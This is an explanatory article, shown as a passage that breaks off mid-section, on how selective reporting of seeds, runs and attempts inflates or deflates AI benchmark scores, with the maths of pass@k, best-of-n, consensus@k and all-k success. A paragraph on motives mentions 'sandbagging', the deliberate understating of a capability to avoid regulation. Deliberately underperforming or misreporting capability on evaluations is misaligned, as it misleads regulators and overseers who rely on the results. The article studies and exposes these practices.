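# Selective reporting of seeds, runs and attempt counts in AI capability results

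## Why one AI system gives many scores, and how choosing among them changes the result

Developers and researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each answer. The same system usually gets different scores when tested twice on the same tasks, and training twice with the same recipe produces two slightly different systems. Anyone who reports a score has therefore often had several to choose from. Selective reporting means publishing only some of these scores, or not reporting how many there were.

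Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve setups of AI coding agents (language models that use tools over many steps) ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They changed nothing between runs of the same setup, but its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. This variation matters because many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

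An attempt is one try by a model at one task, from the prompt to the graded outcome. A run is one complete pass through a benchmark (an evaluation run) or one complete training of a model (a training run), so ten evaluation runs on 500 tasks make 5,000 attempts. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so determines the chance events in a run. The configuration is everything the tester sets: the saved version of the model, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, the limit on output length, and the harness, which is the software that presents the tasks and records the answers.

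### Where chance enters

Training a neural network involves chance. The network begins with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and receives its training examples in shuffled order. Many recipes also switch off random parts of the network at each step. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own tries, adds exploration, meaning that the tries are partly random, so an early lucky success changes what the model practises next. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that fixing the seed reproduces the identical result if everything else stays the same. Repeating that one run doesn't show whether its result is typical.

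Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of randomness separately on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each. Random variation in the training data mattered most. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. Together, these sources changed scores by about as much as published methods had improved on one another. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found the same problem in language models at larger scale. They trained twenty models of a billion parameters each, ten differing only in their initial weights and ten only in data order. Scores also drifted within one training run. Over the last 30 saved versions of a billion-parameter model, accuracy on the question set ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points, so a developer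 who picks which version to report is choosing among noisy scores.

Even after training ends, a model's answers can vary by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but its text can still differ between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order changes the last digits of the result, which can determine which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the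 experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varying by up to 9% across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, all at temperature 0.

A single different token can determine whether a long task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, wrote the same first 93 tokens in two attempts at one software issue. The 94th token differed only in phrasing, but one attempt then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and resolved the issue. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed such splits but did not eliminate them. For Qwen3-32B in one of the two harnesses, the standard deviation between runs even rose, from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

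Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Publishing only the first run would put Qwen far ahead, while publishing only the third would put Gemini far ahead.

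Servers and tools also add variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six settings for memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under the tightest limit, and failures of the test machinery fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Part of the difference is due to bad luck, such as a momentary memory spike that kills a program. But above about three times the recommended resources, the agent also began to succeed with resource-heavy methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, so the memory limit is a part of the configuration that a tester can choose. The company's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure that effect.

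Graders' scores can vary too, especially when the grader is a language model. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran its judges at temperature 0 and reported the mean and standard deviation of three runs. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding setup five times and found that the agent contributed more to the variation than the judges did. Whether the agent reached a finished state that passed formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall index.

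### What choosing the best score adds

Suppose a tester makes *n* runs that are equally good in truth, so that their scores differ only by chance, and suppose those scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tester publishes the highest. On average that score is μ + *c*σ, where *c* depends only on *n*:

*c* = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

φ(*x*) is the density of the standard normal distribution at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*. In the integrand, the density for one run scoring *x* is multiplied by the chance that the other *n* − 1 runs all score lower, and by *n* because any of the runs may be the highest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* tabulates the expected distance from the lowest draw to the highest, which is twice *c* because the normal curve is symmetric. Multiplying *c* by the standard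 deviation of real scores and adding their mean converts it to their scale, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains.

| Runs made | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points, if σ = 1.5 | In points, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 12.5 |

The selection effect is the amount by which the chosen score exceeds what a fresh run would be expected to give. It grows slowly with the number of runs. Choosing the better of two runs brings more than a third of the gain from choosing the best of ten, so a tester can shift a result without a large budget or a systematic search.

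The middle column uses σ = 1.5 points, the median across the setups of Bjarnason and colleagues, whose data also allow a check on the formula. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table predicts a best-of-ten score of 36.7%, and the actual best was 37.0%. Eleven of the twelve setups also passed a standard test for normality, which the formula assumes, although ten runs per setup give the test little power. The gain from picking the best score is smaller when runs are correlated. When the candidates differ in real quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference and the rest is luck.

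Picking the best of many runs inflates the score even when each run comes from a different person. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) describes a case where 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), each with a true accuracy of 90%, take the same 3,000-item test once. The best of them scores 91.7% on average, and the field then treats that score as the state of the art. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91%, a real advance by the usual statistical standard, would beat it only one time in ten. The inflation is much larger on small tests. If 1,000 programs each guess 20 coin flips, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 90% or more of them right.

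### Choosing whole runs and choosing attempts

A tester can select among whole runs or among the attempts at each task, and the two methods give very different scores. Take a benchmark of 100 independent tasks and a model that solves each of them half the time. One run averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 5 points. The best of five runs is expected to score about 1.16 standard deviations above that average, so a tester who publishes only the best run would report 50 + 1.16 × 5, or about 56%, on average. If the tester instead counts a task as solved when any of its five attempts succeeds, the chance of failing a task is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the expected score is about 97%.

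Picking the best of five runs and any-of-five scoring both use the same 500 attempts. A whole run includes unlucky failures as well as lucky successes, which limits how far its score can stray from the average. Any-of-five scoring ignores the failures on every task that was solved at least once. A larger benchmark therefore reduces only the gain from picking the best run. With 10,000 tasks, the standard deviation of a run's score shrinks to half a percentage point and the best of five runs averages 50.6%, while any-of-five scoring still gives 97%.

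Real tasks vary in difficulty, so counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds raises a score less than it would if all tasks were equally hard. If each task had the same chance of success, DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% would rise to 88% under this any-of-five scoring. Bjarnason and colleagues found 52.9%, because the agent almost always solves some issues and almost never solves others, and repetition changes little for either kind. *AgentLens* shows a similar division among 32 test points, of which 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Even so, any-of-five scoring raised DeepSWE-preview's score by 18.5 points, compared with 2.6 for choosing the best of ten whole runs.

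A score can also be imprecise when runs agree closely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, and data noise, which comes from the sample of questions. Rerunning a benchmark reveals only prediction noise. A model that got 50 of 100 questions right and gave identical answers every time would show no spread between runs, but its score would still vary across new sets of 100 similar questions, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

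### Names, motives and disclosure

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists several dozen ways in which reported results go wrong, four of which are relevant here. A golden seed is a seed that a researcher tried along with several others and reported because it did well. Rerunning until a win means repeating an evaluation until one's own system comes out ahead. Harness hacking means choosing or adjusting the evaluation software to favour one's own model. A single-run point score is a score from one run, reported without a margin of error.

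These practices require different degrees of intent. Reporting a golden seed or stopping reruns at a win requires someone to see the weaker results and leave them out, though that person may not regard it as deception. A researcher who repeats only the disappointing evaluations, assuming something broke, raises the average just as a cheat would. Harness hacking can be deliberate, or it can result from ordinary work when engineers fix every fault that hurts their own model and never look for faults that hurt a rival's. Reporting a single-run point score requires no intent. It may be an honest report of the only run, but it still doesn't show how fragile a lead is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a one-run lead of 0.054 on a family of tasks in which a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

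Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* lists eight practices, only some of which readers can detect. A reader can see that error margins are missing but not that training runs were cherry-picked, so Trosten left cherry-picking out of a survey of ten highly cited computer-vision papers. None of the ten reported measures of uncertainty or significance tests. The sample is small, comes from one field and was judged by one reader, but it suggests that leaving out this information through carelessness was normal practice, which would have made deliberate cherry-picking harder to notice.

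Choosing among scores can also make a result look worse. In the 100-task example, the worst of five runs averages 44%, and the score falls to 3% if a task counts only when all five attempts succeed. High scores help a company sell its model, while low scores help a company argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes developers intentionally understating a capability, for instance to avoid regulation, as a form of "sandbagging".

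Making many attempts is fine as long as the reader is told how the score was chosen from them. A programming tool that can check its own output against tests may well try five times and keep a version that passes, and the any-of-five rate is the useful one for a buyer of that tool. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing it next to the single-attempt rate (pass@1) and the rate at which every attempt succeeds. The example model's result is accurately described as "97% of tasks solved at least once in five attempts", but not as "97% accuracy" in a column beside a competitor's single-attempt 50%. Similarly, a reader who knows that 56% was the highest of five runs, and that one run varies by 5 points, can subtract the 6 points added by choosing the highest.

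## What pass@k, best-of-n, majority vote and all-k success measure

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This is the task's pass@k, and the benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its tasks.

The same attempts can yield several other scores. A tester can keep one answer per task, chosen by a scorer or a vote, or can require every attempt to succeed. The table applies each rule to five attempts at a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time.

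| Measure | How five attempts become one result | Score | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Average the five grades | 60% | How often a single answer will be right |
| pass@5, which is also best-of-5 by the true grade | Count a success if any attempt is right | 99% | How often five attempts will include a right answer, for someone able to recognise it |
| Best-of-5 with a real scorer | Keep the attempt that the scorer rates highest | Usually between 60% and 99% | How often a product that makes five attempts and delivers one will be right |
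| Consensus@5 | Keep the most common answer | 68% | How often a vote among five attempts will be right |
| All-5 success | Count a success only if every attempt is right | 8% | How often the model will be right five times in a row |

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it the usual measure for models that write programs. The 2021 paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts. Its chance of success varied widely between problems. Three that the paper prints have single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula above, even the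 hardest of the three has a pass@100 of 39%.

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly *k* attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. That estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k* (they used 200), counted the *c* successes, and computed

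estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive the formula by considering every group of *k* attempts that can be drawn from the *n*. Each group is a set of *k* independent tries, so the chance that all of them failed is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Of the C(*n*, *k*) groups, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is an average of many estimates that are each correct on average, so it is also correct on average, or unbiased. If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

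A more obvious method is to estimate *p* as *c*/*n* and substitute it into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and *k* = 5, this plug-in method gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410, while the unbiased formula gives 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447. If the true *p* is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.410, but the plug-in estimates average 0.378 over many sets of 20 attempts. The number of successes varies between sets, and because the curve flattens as *p* rises, a count that is low by chance lowers the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

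Chen and colleagues also explain this bias by noting that the plug-in method amounts to drawing *k* attempts from the pool of *n* and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failure can be drawn twice, which leaves fewer distinct chances to succeed. In their tests, the bias persisted even when *n* was more than five times *k*. Because the bias shrinks as *n* grows, a developer using the plug-in method could raise a model's score just by making more attempts.

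No formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@k from fewer than *k* attempts. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. With *n* attempts, the probability of each possible sequence of results is a product of *n* factors, each *p* or 1 − *p*, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree *k*, so the two cannot agree for every *p* when *n* is smaller than *k*. Walder and Karkhanis take this result from a 1950 theorem of Kolmogorov. Estimating pass@100 from 20 attempts therefore requires an added assumption about the tasks.

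Estimates are also unstable when *k* is close to *n*. If exactly one attempt succeeds, the formula reduces to *k*/*n*, so one lucky success in 20 attempts raises the estimate for that task from 0 to 5% for pass@1, 25% for pass@5 and 100% for pass@20. Walder and Karkhanis show that for large *n* the variance on one task is about *k*²*p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹/*n*. At *p* = 0.1 and 20 attempts, this gives a standard deviation of 7 points for pass@1 and 22 for pass@5. Averaging over many tasks reduces both standard deviations, but the one for pass@5 remains about three times as large.

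Reported scores are often based on different numbers of attempts (*n*). According to *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of Python problems, the team behind the code model StarCoder made 200 attempts per problem with open models but 20 with models available only through an API. The unbiased formula makes these scores comparable on average, but random error is about three times as large with 20 attempts as with 200.

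The formula gives badly wrong scores if *n* counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring software that enters the number of unit tests as *n* and the number passed as *c*, all from one attempt. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, although both programs are broken. On simulated agents, this mistake inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97. In a pilot on five software issues, a real agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one issue. These experiments do not show how many published benchmarks contain the error. The paper's proposed replacement, "reliability@k", is the ordinary pass@k formula with attempts counted properly, so despite its name it still requires only one success in *k* attempts.

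### Equal single-attempt scores can hide different models

Pass@1 does not determine pass@k. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10%. If the first has a 10% chance of solving every task, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the second always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is 10%. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard, and lowest when the model's result on each task never changes, in which case it equals pass@1.

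*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that OpenAI's code-cushman-001 and Meta's Code-LLaMA-7B both solved 33.5% of HumanEval on one attempt, but with 100 attempts they solved 77.4% and 85.9%, respectively. The survey's figures come from different papers, so differences in prompting and sampling may explain part of the gap.

The best sampling temperature depends on *k*. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes each answer less reliable but the set of answers more varied, which helps pass@100 because it counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred answers is right. If a developer publishes both scores at their best settings, nobody using the model at one temperature would get both. For the rival model GPT-Neo, the same paper reports the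 best result from three temperatures, which adds a small selection effect in GPT-Neo's favour. Readers can allow for this because the paper discloses it.

### Choosing one answer with a scorer or a vote

A user who wants a single answer benefits from a correct attempt only if something selects it. Best-of-n with a real scorer includes this selection step. The scorer may be a second model trained to rate answers, a set of tests the user has, or the model's own confidence. Best-of-n by the true grade selects with the benchmark's answer key, so on right-or-wrong tasks it is the same as pass@n.

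Chen and colleagues measured both pass@k and best-of-n on Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, 77.5% of problems had at least one program that passed the hidden tests. When the team instead kept only the program with the highest average log-probability, a measure of how likely the model rated its own tokens, 44.5% passed, about a sixth of the possible gain over one attempt. Ranking programs by total instead of average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random, partly because a total penalises long programs. Scorers have improved since 2021, but readers can't interpret a best-of-n figure unless the developer says how the answers were chosen.

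Consensus@k needs no scorer. The tester groups identical answers and grades the most common one, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays or programs, which are rarely identical. More attempts make the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A large vote will almost always be right, although most single attempts fail. If the right answer stays at 40% but one wrong answer makes up 50% of attempts, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and adding attempts makes a wrong result more likely. Pass@k approaches 100% in both cases as k grows.

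Some authors reserve "majority vote" for an answer that more than half of the attempts share. With enough attempts, a task then counts as solved only if *p* exceeds one half. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out that choosing the most common answer has no such fixed threshold, because the share needed to win depends on how the wrong answers are split. Their paper, *Beyond Pass@k*, is earlier than the one by Jiang and colleagues with the same short title.

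### Requiring every attempt to succeed

*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer requests under a company's rules, introduced all-k success under the name pass^k. A programmer can discard failed attempts, but a customer-service agent deals with each customer once, so its failures affect real people. For one task the measure is *p*ᵏ, so an agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of handling it correctly for eight customers in a row. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and repeated attempts start from the same request and the same database. The outcome varies only because the two models word their messages differently. All-k success therefore tests whether the agent copes with ordinary variation in conversation.

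The unbiased estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 attempts and *k* = 5, it gives 0.553, while the plug-in figure is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Unlike with pass@k, the plug-in bias makes the model look better, because the curve *p*ᵏ is convex. A tester who has the number of successes and attempts on each task can calculate and publish both pass@k and all-k success for any *k* up to *n* without running more attempts. Calculating consensus@k also requires the answers themselves.

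The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time remained wide in 2026. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in real software products, with exact requirements for the final state and no partial credit. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. Over three attempts per task, it solved 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% every time. GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6% on the same two measures. The models therefore solved some tasks in one or two of the three attempts, about 29% of tasks for Kimi-K3 and 25% for GPT-5.5. If all tasks had been equally hard for Kimi-K3, it would have solved 98% at least once and 40% every time. Much of its unreliability is therefore concentrated on particular tasks.

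*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing all-3 success by pass@1. The ratio separates consistency from skill, but it can mislead when reported alone, because an agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest gets a perfect score of 1.

### When repeated guessing looks like ability

Pass@k assumes that someone will recognise the successful attempt. Tests can often identify a correct program, and a proof checker can identify a correct formal proof. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) say in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that code suits methods that generate many candidates because tests are available. On a multiple-choice exam, only the answer key can identify the right letter, and the user doesn't have it.

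Guessing also raises pass@*k* on such questions. Random guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right on each try and a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten tries. For the yes-or-no question in the table, giving each answer once guarantees a pass@2 of 100%. When there are more possible answers, guessing takes more attempts to have the same effect. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing reaches 6% at *k* = 64 and 63% at *k* = 1,000.

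Dragoi and colleagues found an example in OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. One set of its probability questions has only 30 different correct answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had poor accuracy on single attempts at this set, but reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts per question. More generally, any task with a success chance above zero counts as solved if *k* is large enough.

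Blind guessing almost never produces a working program, so high-k scores on code are better evidence of skill. But if a problem has only a few tests, a wrong program can pass them all and count as a success, and a hundred attempts give a hundred chances for that to happen.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

On a single task, the failure rate (1 − *p*)ᵏ shrinks exponentially with *k*, but whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Code-LLaMA-7B's HumanEval scores in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* were 33.5% for one attempt, 59.6% for ten and 85.9% for a hundred, so each tenfold increase added about 26 points. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown and colleagues, highlighted that such growth continues over several orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues, summarising work on repeated sampling up to 2024, likewise report that pass@k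 rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of *k*.

The range of difficulty among tasks explains this pattern. After *k* attempts, a model has solved most of the tasks that it has more than about a 1/*k* chance of solving on each attempt. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks with success chances of 10% to 100%, 1% to 10%, and 0.1% to 1%. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve most of another group, so the score rises by the same amount each time.

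Other mixtures of difficulty produce power laws, in which the failure rate falls in proportion to a fixed power of *k*. If the tasks' chances of success, *p*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), or 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every task had a 50% chance of success, nine attempts would leave 0.2% unsolved. More generally, if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, the failure rate eventually falls like *k*⁻ᵇ. With *b* = 0.5, a tester needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut failures to a tenth.

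The growth in pass@k therefore depends on the hardest tasks, where estimates from a few attempts are least reliable. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its chance of success on each attempt could be 3% or zero. Those two rates imply very different scores at *k* = 1,000, so extending a fitted curve beyond the attempts made means predicting results on tasks that nobody has yet seen the model solve.

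How much pass@k grows with more attempts also depends on how much the attempts differ, so a pass@200 score reflects the search method as well as the model. Wang and colleagues observed that repeated attempts at a programming problem often change details but keep the same wrong approach. They had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs from each idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so success depended mostly on finding the right idea. Their method, PlanSearch, makes a model list observations about the problem and combine them into different plans before it writes any code. On the competitive-programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the best model without search solved 41.4% of problems in one attempt. With 200 attempts, the best result from plain repetition was 60.6%, and PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.0%.

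### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

High-*k* scores are central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Dragoi and colleagues summarise several studies that compared models before and after this training. The trained model led at small *k*, but the original model usually overtook it at very large *k*. Some researchers concluded that the training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, and even narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Follow-up studies found that the range can grow or shrink depending on the subject. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had seen a similar reversal, in which the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite overtook the version trained to follow instructions as the number of attempts rose. The same happened for many other models and benchmarks,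 but not all.

*AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method of this kind, defends pass@k as the right measure for such comparisons. Single-attempt accuracy mostly reflects the answer a model prefers. A scorer or a vote can miss a correct solution that the model sometimes produces, while pass@k counts that solution even if it is rare.

To Dragoi and colleagues this sensitivity is a flaw wherever luck can produce a right answer. They propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the model's success chance is at least τ. Writing this share as *G*(τ), they prove that

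pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ *G*(τ) dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For *k* = 1 every threshold has equal weight. For *k* = 100, 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, and the score says almost nothing about whether the model can solve a task reliably.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement-learning methods and tested the resulting models on problems unlike those used in training. On the OMEGA probability questions, the original model had a much higher pass@*k* than the trained models at very large *k*. It also scored well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%. Blind guessing among the 30 possible answers would succeed 3.3% of the time, so success rates below that are no evidence of reasoning. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the original model solved 1.1% of problems in at least 80% of attempts,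 while the best trained model solved 23.3%.

The trained models also ranked differently under Cover@τ than under pass@1. On an integration task from another collection, Reasoning Gym, the common method GRPO had the highest pass@1, at 59.7%. A variant called KL-Cov had a pass@1 of 58.6%, but it solved 56.3% of the problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GRPO.

These results undermine the claim that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range where the evidence for it comes from easily guessed answers. They do not explain the reversal that Wang and colleagues saw in programming, where guessing hardly helps. The training objective may be part of the explanation there, because rewarding each attempt separately encourages a model to repeat its safest approach. Walder and Karkhanis instead gave attempts credit for belonging to groups that contain a success, which rewards variety.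 On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Gemma 2 9B reached a pass@16 of 48.4% when trained for groups of eight, compared with 42.6% under ordinary training, but its pass@1 was lower, at 20.7% compared with 22.2%. On a set of harder visual puzzles, ordinary training stalled at a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2%, while the group method reached 26.7% and 44.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to lower high-k scores. The experiments used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

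Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an "ability". No finite test can show that training created an ability from nothing. Even if a model fails all of 1,000 attempts, its success rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, someone with an automatic checker can find that success, so for them the original model already had the ability and training reduced the number of attempts needed. Someone without a checker cannot pick out the one success among 999 failures, so for them training that makes success common adds something new in practice.

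### The Bayesian alternative and the case for pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object to pass@k on statistical grounds: it often ranks models wrongly when attempts are few. They recommend estimating each question's success chance by Bayesian inference, which combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. If the prior treats all values of *p* as equally likely, *c* successes in *n* attempts give an estimate of *m* = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The model's score μ is the average of *m* over the *M* questions, and its uncertainty follows directly:

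σ² = Σ *m*(1 − *m*) / [*M*²(*n* + 3)]

One test compares two models by dividing the difference in their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the result is above 1.645, there is about a 95% probability that the higher-scoring model is really better on these questions. A lower result is treated as a tie.

The paper proves that this score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, because it shrinks every model's average towards one half by the same amount. Its advantage over average accuracy is in the error margin. One simulation used 11 sets of biased coins to represent models answering 30 questions. Two of these simulated models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked the two correctly 84% of the time, and 95% confidence required about 199 attempts per question.

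The team then ran 20 open models 80 times each on four mathematics contests of 30 questions each, making 192,000 attempts in total. For 11 of the models, they measured how many attempts per question it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On the HMMT contest, this took an average of 44 attempts with the Bayesian score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO, it took 27 and 49. With all 20 models, the order could still be changing after 80 attempts per question on every contest.

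That comparison judged pass@k against a final ranking based on average accuracy over the 80 attempts. A model that solves more problems occasionally but fewer consistently should rank differently under pass@8, and that difference was counted as an error. The results show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model is more accurate on a single attempt, but not that it fails to measure how often a model solves a problem in at least one of k attempts.

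Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k, and the software that Hariri and colleagues released includes error margins for it, but the estimate can depend heavily on the prior. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, gives a pass@5 of 0.488, while the unbiased formula gives 0.447. With no successes in 20 attempts, the same prior gives a pass@100 of 0.83, which comes almost entirely from the prior. A prior that is harmless for ranking models can therefore produce an alarming or reassuring pass@k at large *k* with little evidence behind it.

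Pass@k is still the right measure when one success is enough and someone can recognise it, as with a mathematician who has a proof checker or an attacker who can test whether an exploit works. An average would understate what either could achieve with many attempts. The objection of Dragoi and colleagues applies mainly to a single score at a large *k*. In their example, one model has a 50% chance on every task, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. At *k* = 10, the first scores 99.9% and the second 50%, which hides the second model's dependability. All-10 success reverses the ranking, with 0.1% for the first model and 50% for the second.

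## Choosing among training seeds: what reinforcement-learning reproducibility studies found

Golden seeds are training seeds that developers report because they did well. Most of what researchers know about them comes from reinforcement learning, where luck during training usually affects results more than in other kinds of machine learning.

Unlike a supervised model, which trains on the same fixed set of labelled examples in every run, a reinforcement-learning model (or agent) produces its own data, so its early actions determine what it can learn from next. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, describe a simulated swimmer that can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. An agent that finds this trick early keeps practising it and may never try the movements that would teach it to swim.

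Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal curve, and some had two peaks. For comparison, they also trained image classifiers 100 times each, and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile scores never exceeded 5% of the possible range.

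When results have two peaks, reporting only the best run is more misleading than the expected-maximum table suggests, because that table assumes a normal distribution. If 30% of runs fail, the best of three is a failure only 2.7% of the time, so a reader who sees only that run learns almost nothing about how often the method fails.

### Two groups of five identical runs

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, asked whether someone could make an algorithm look significantly better or worse by changing only the seed. They asked this because several known codebases, including rllab, which they used themselves, contained code for finding the best seed. Many papers also reported only the highest average reward reached during training.

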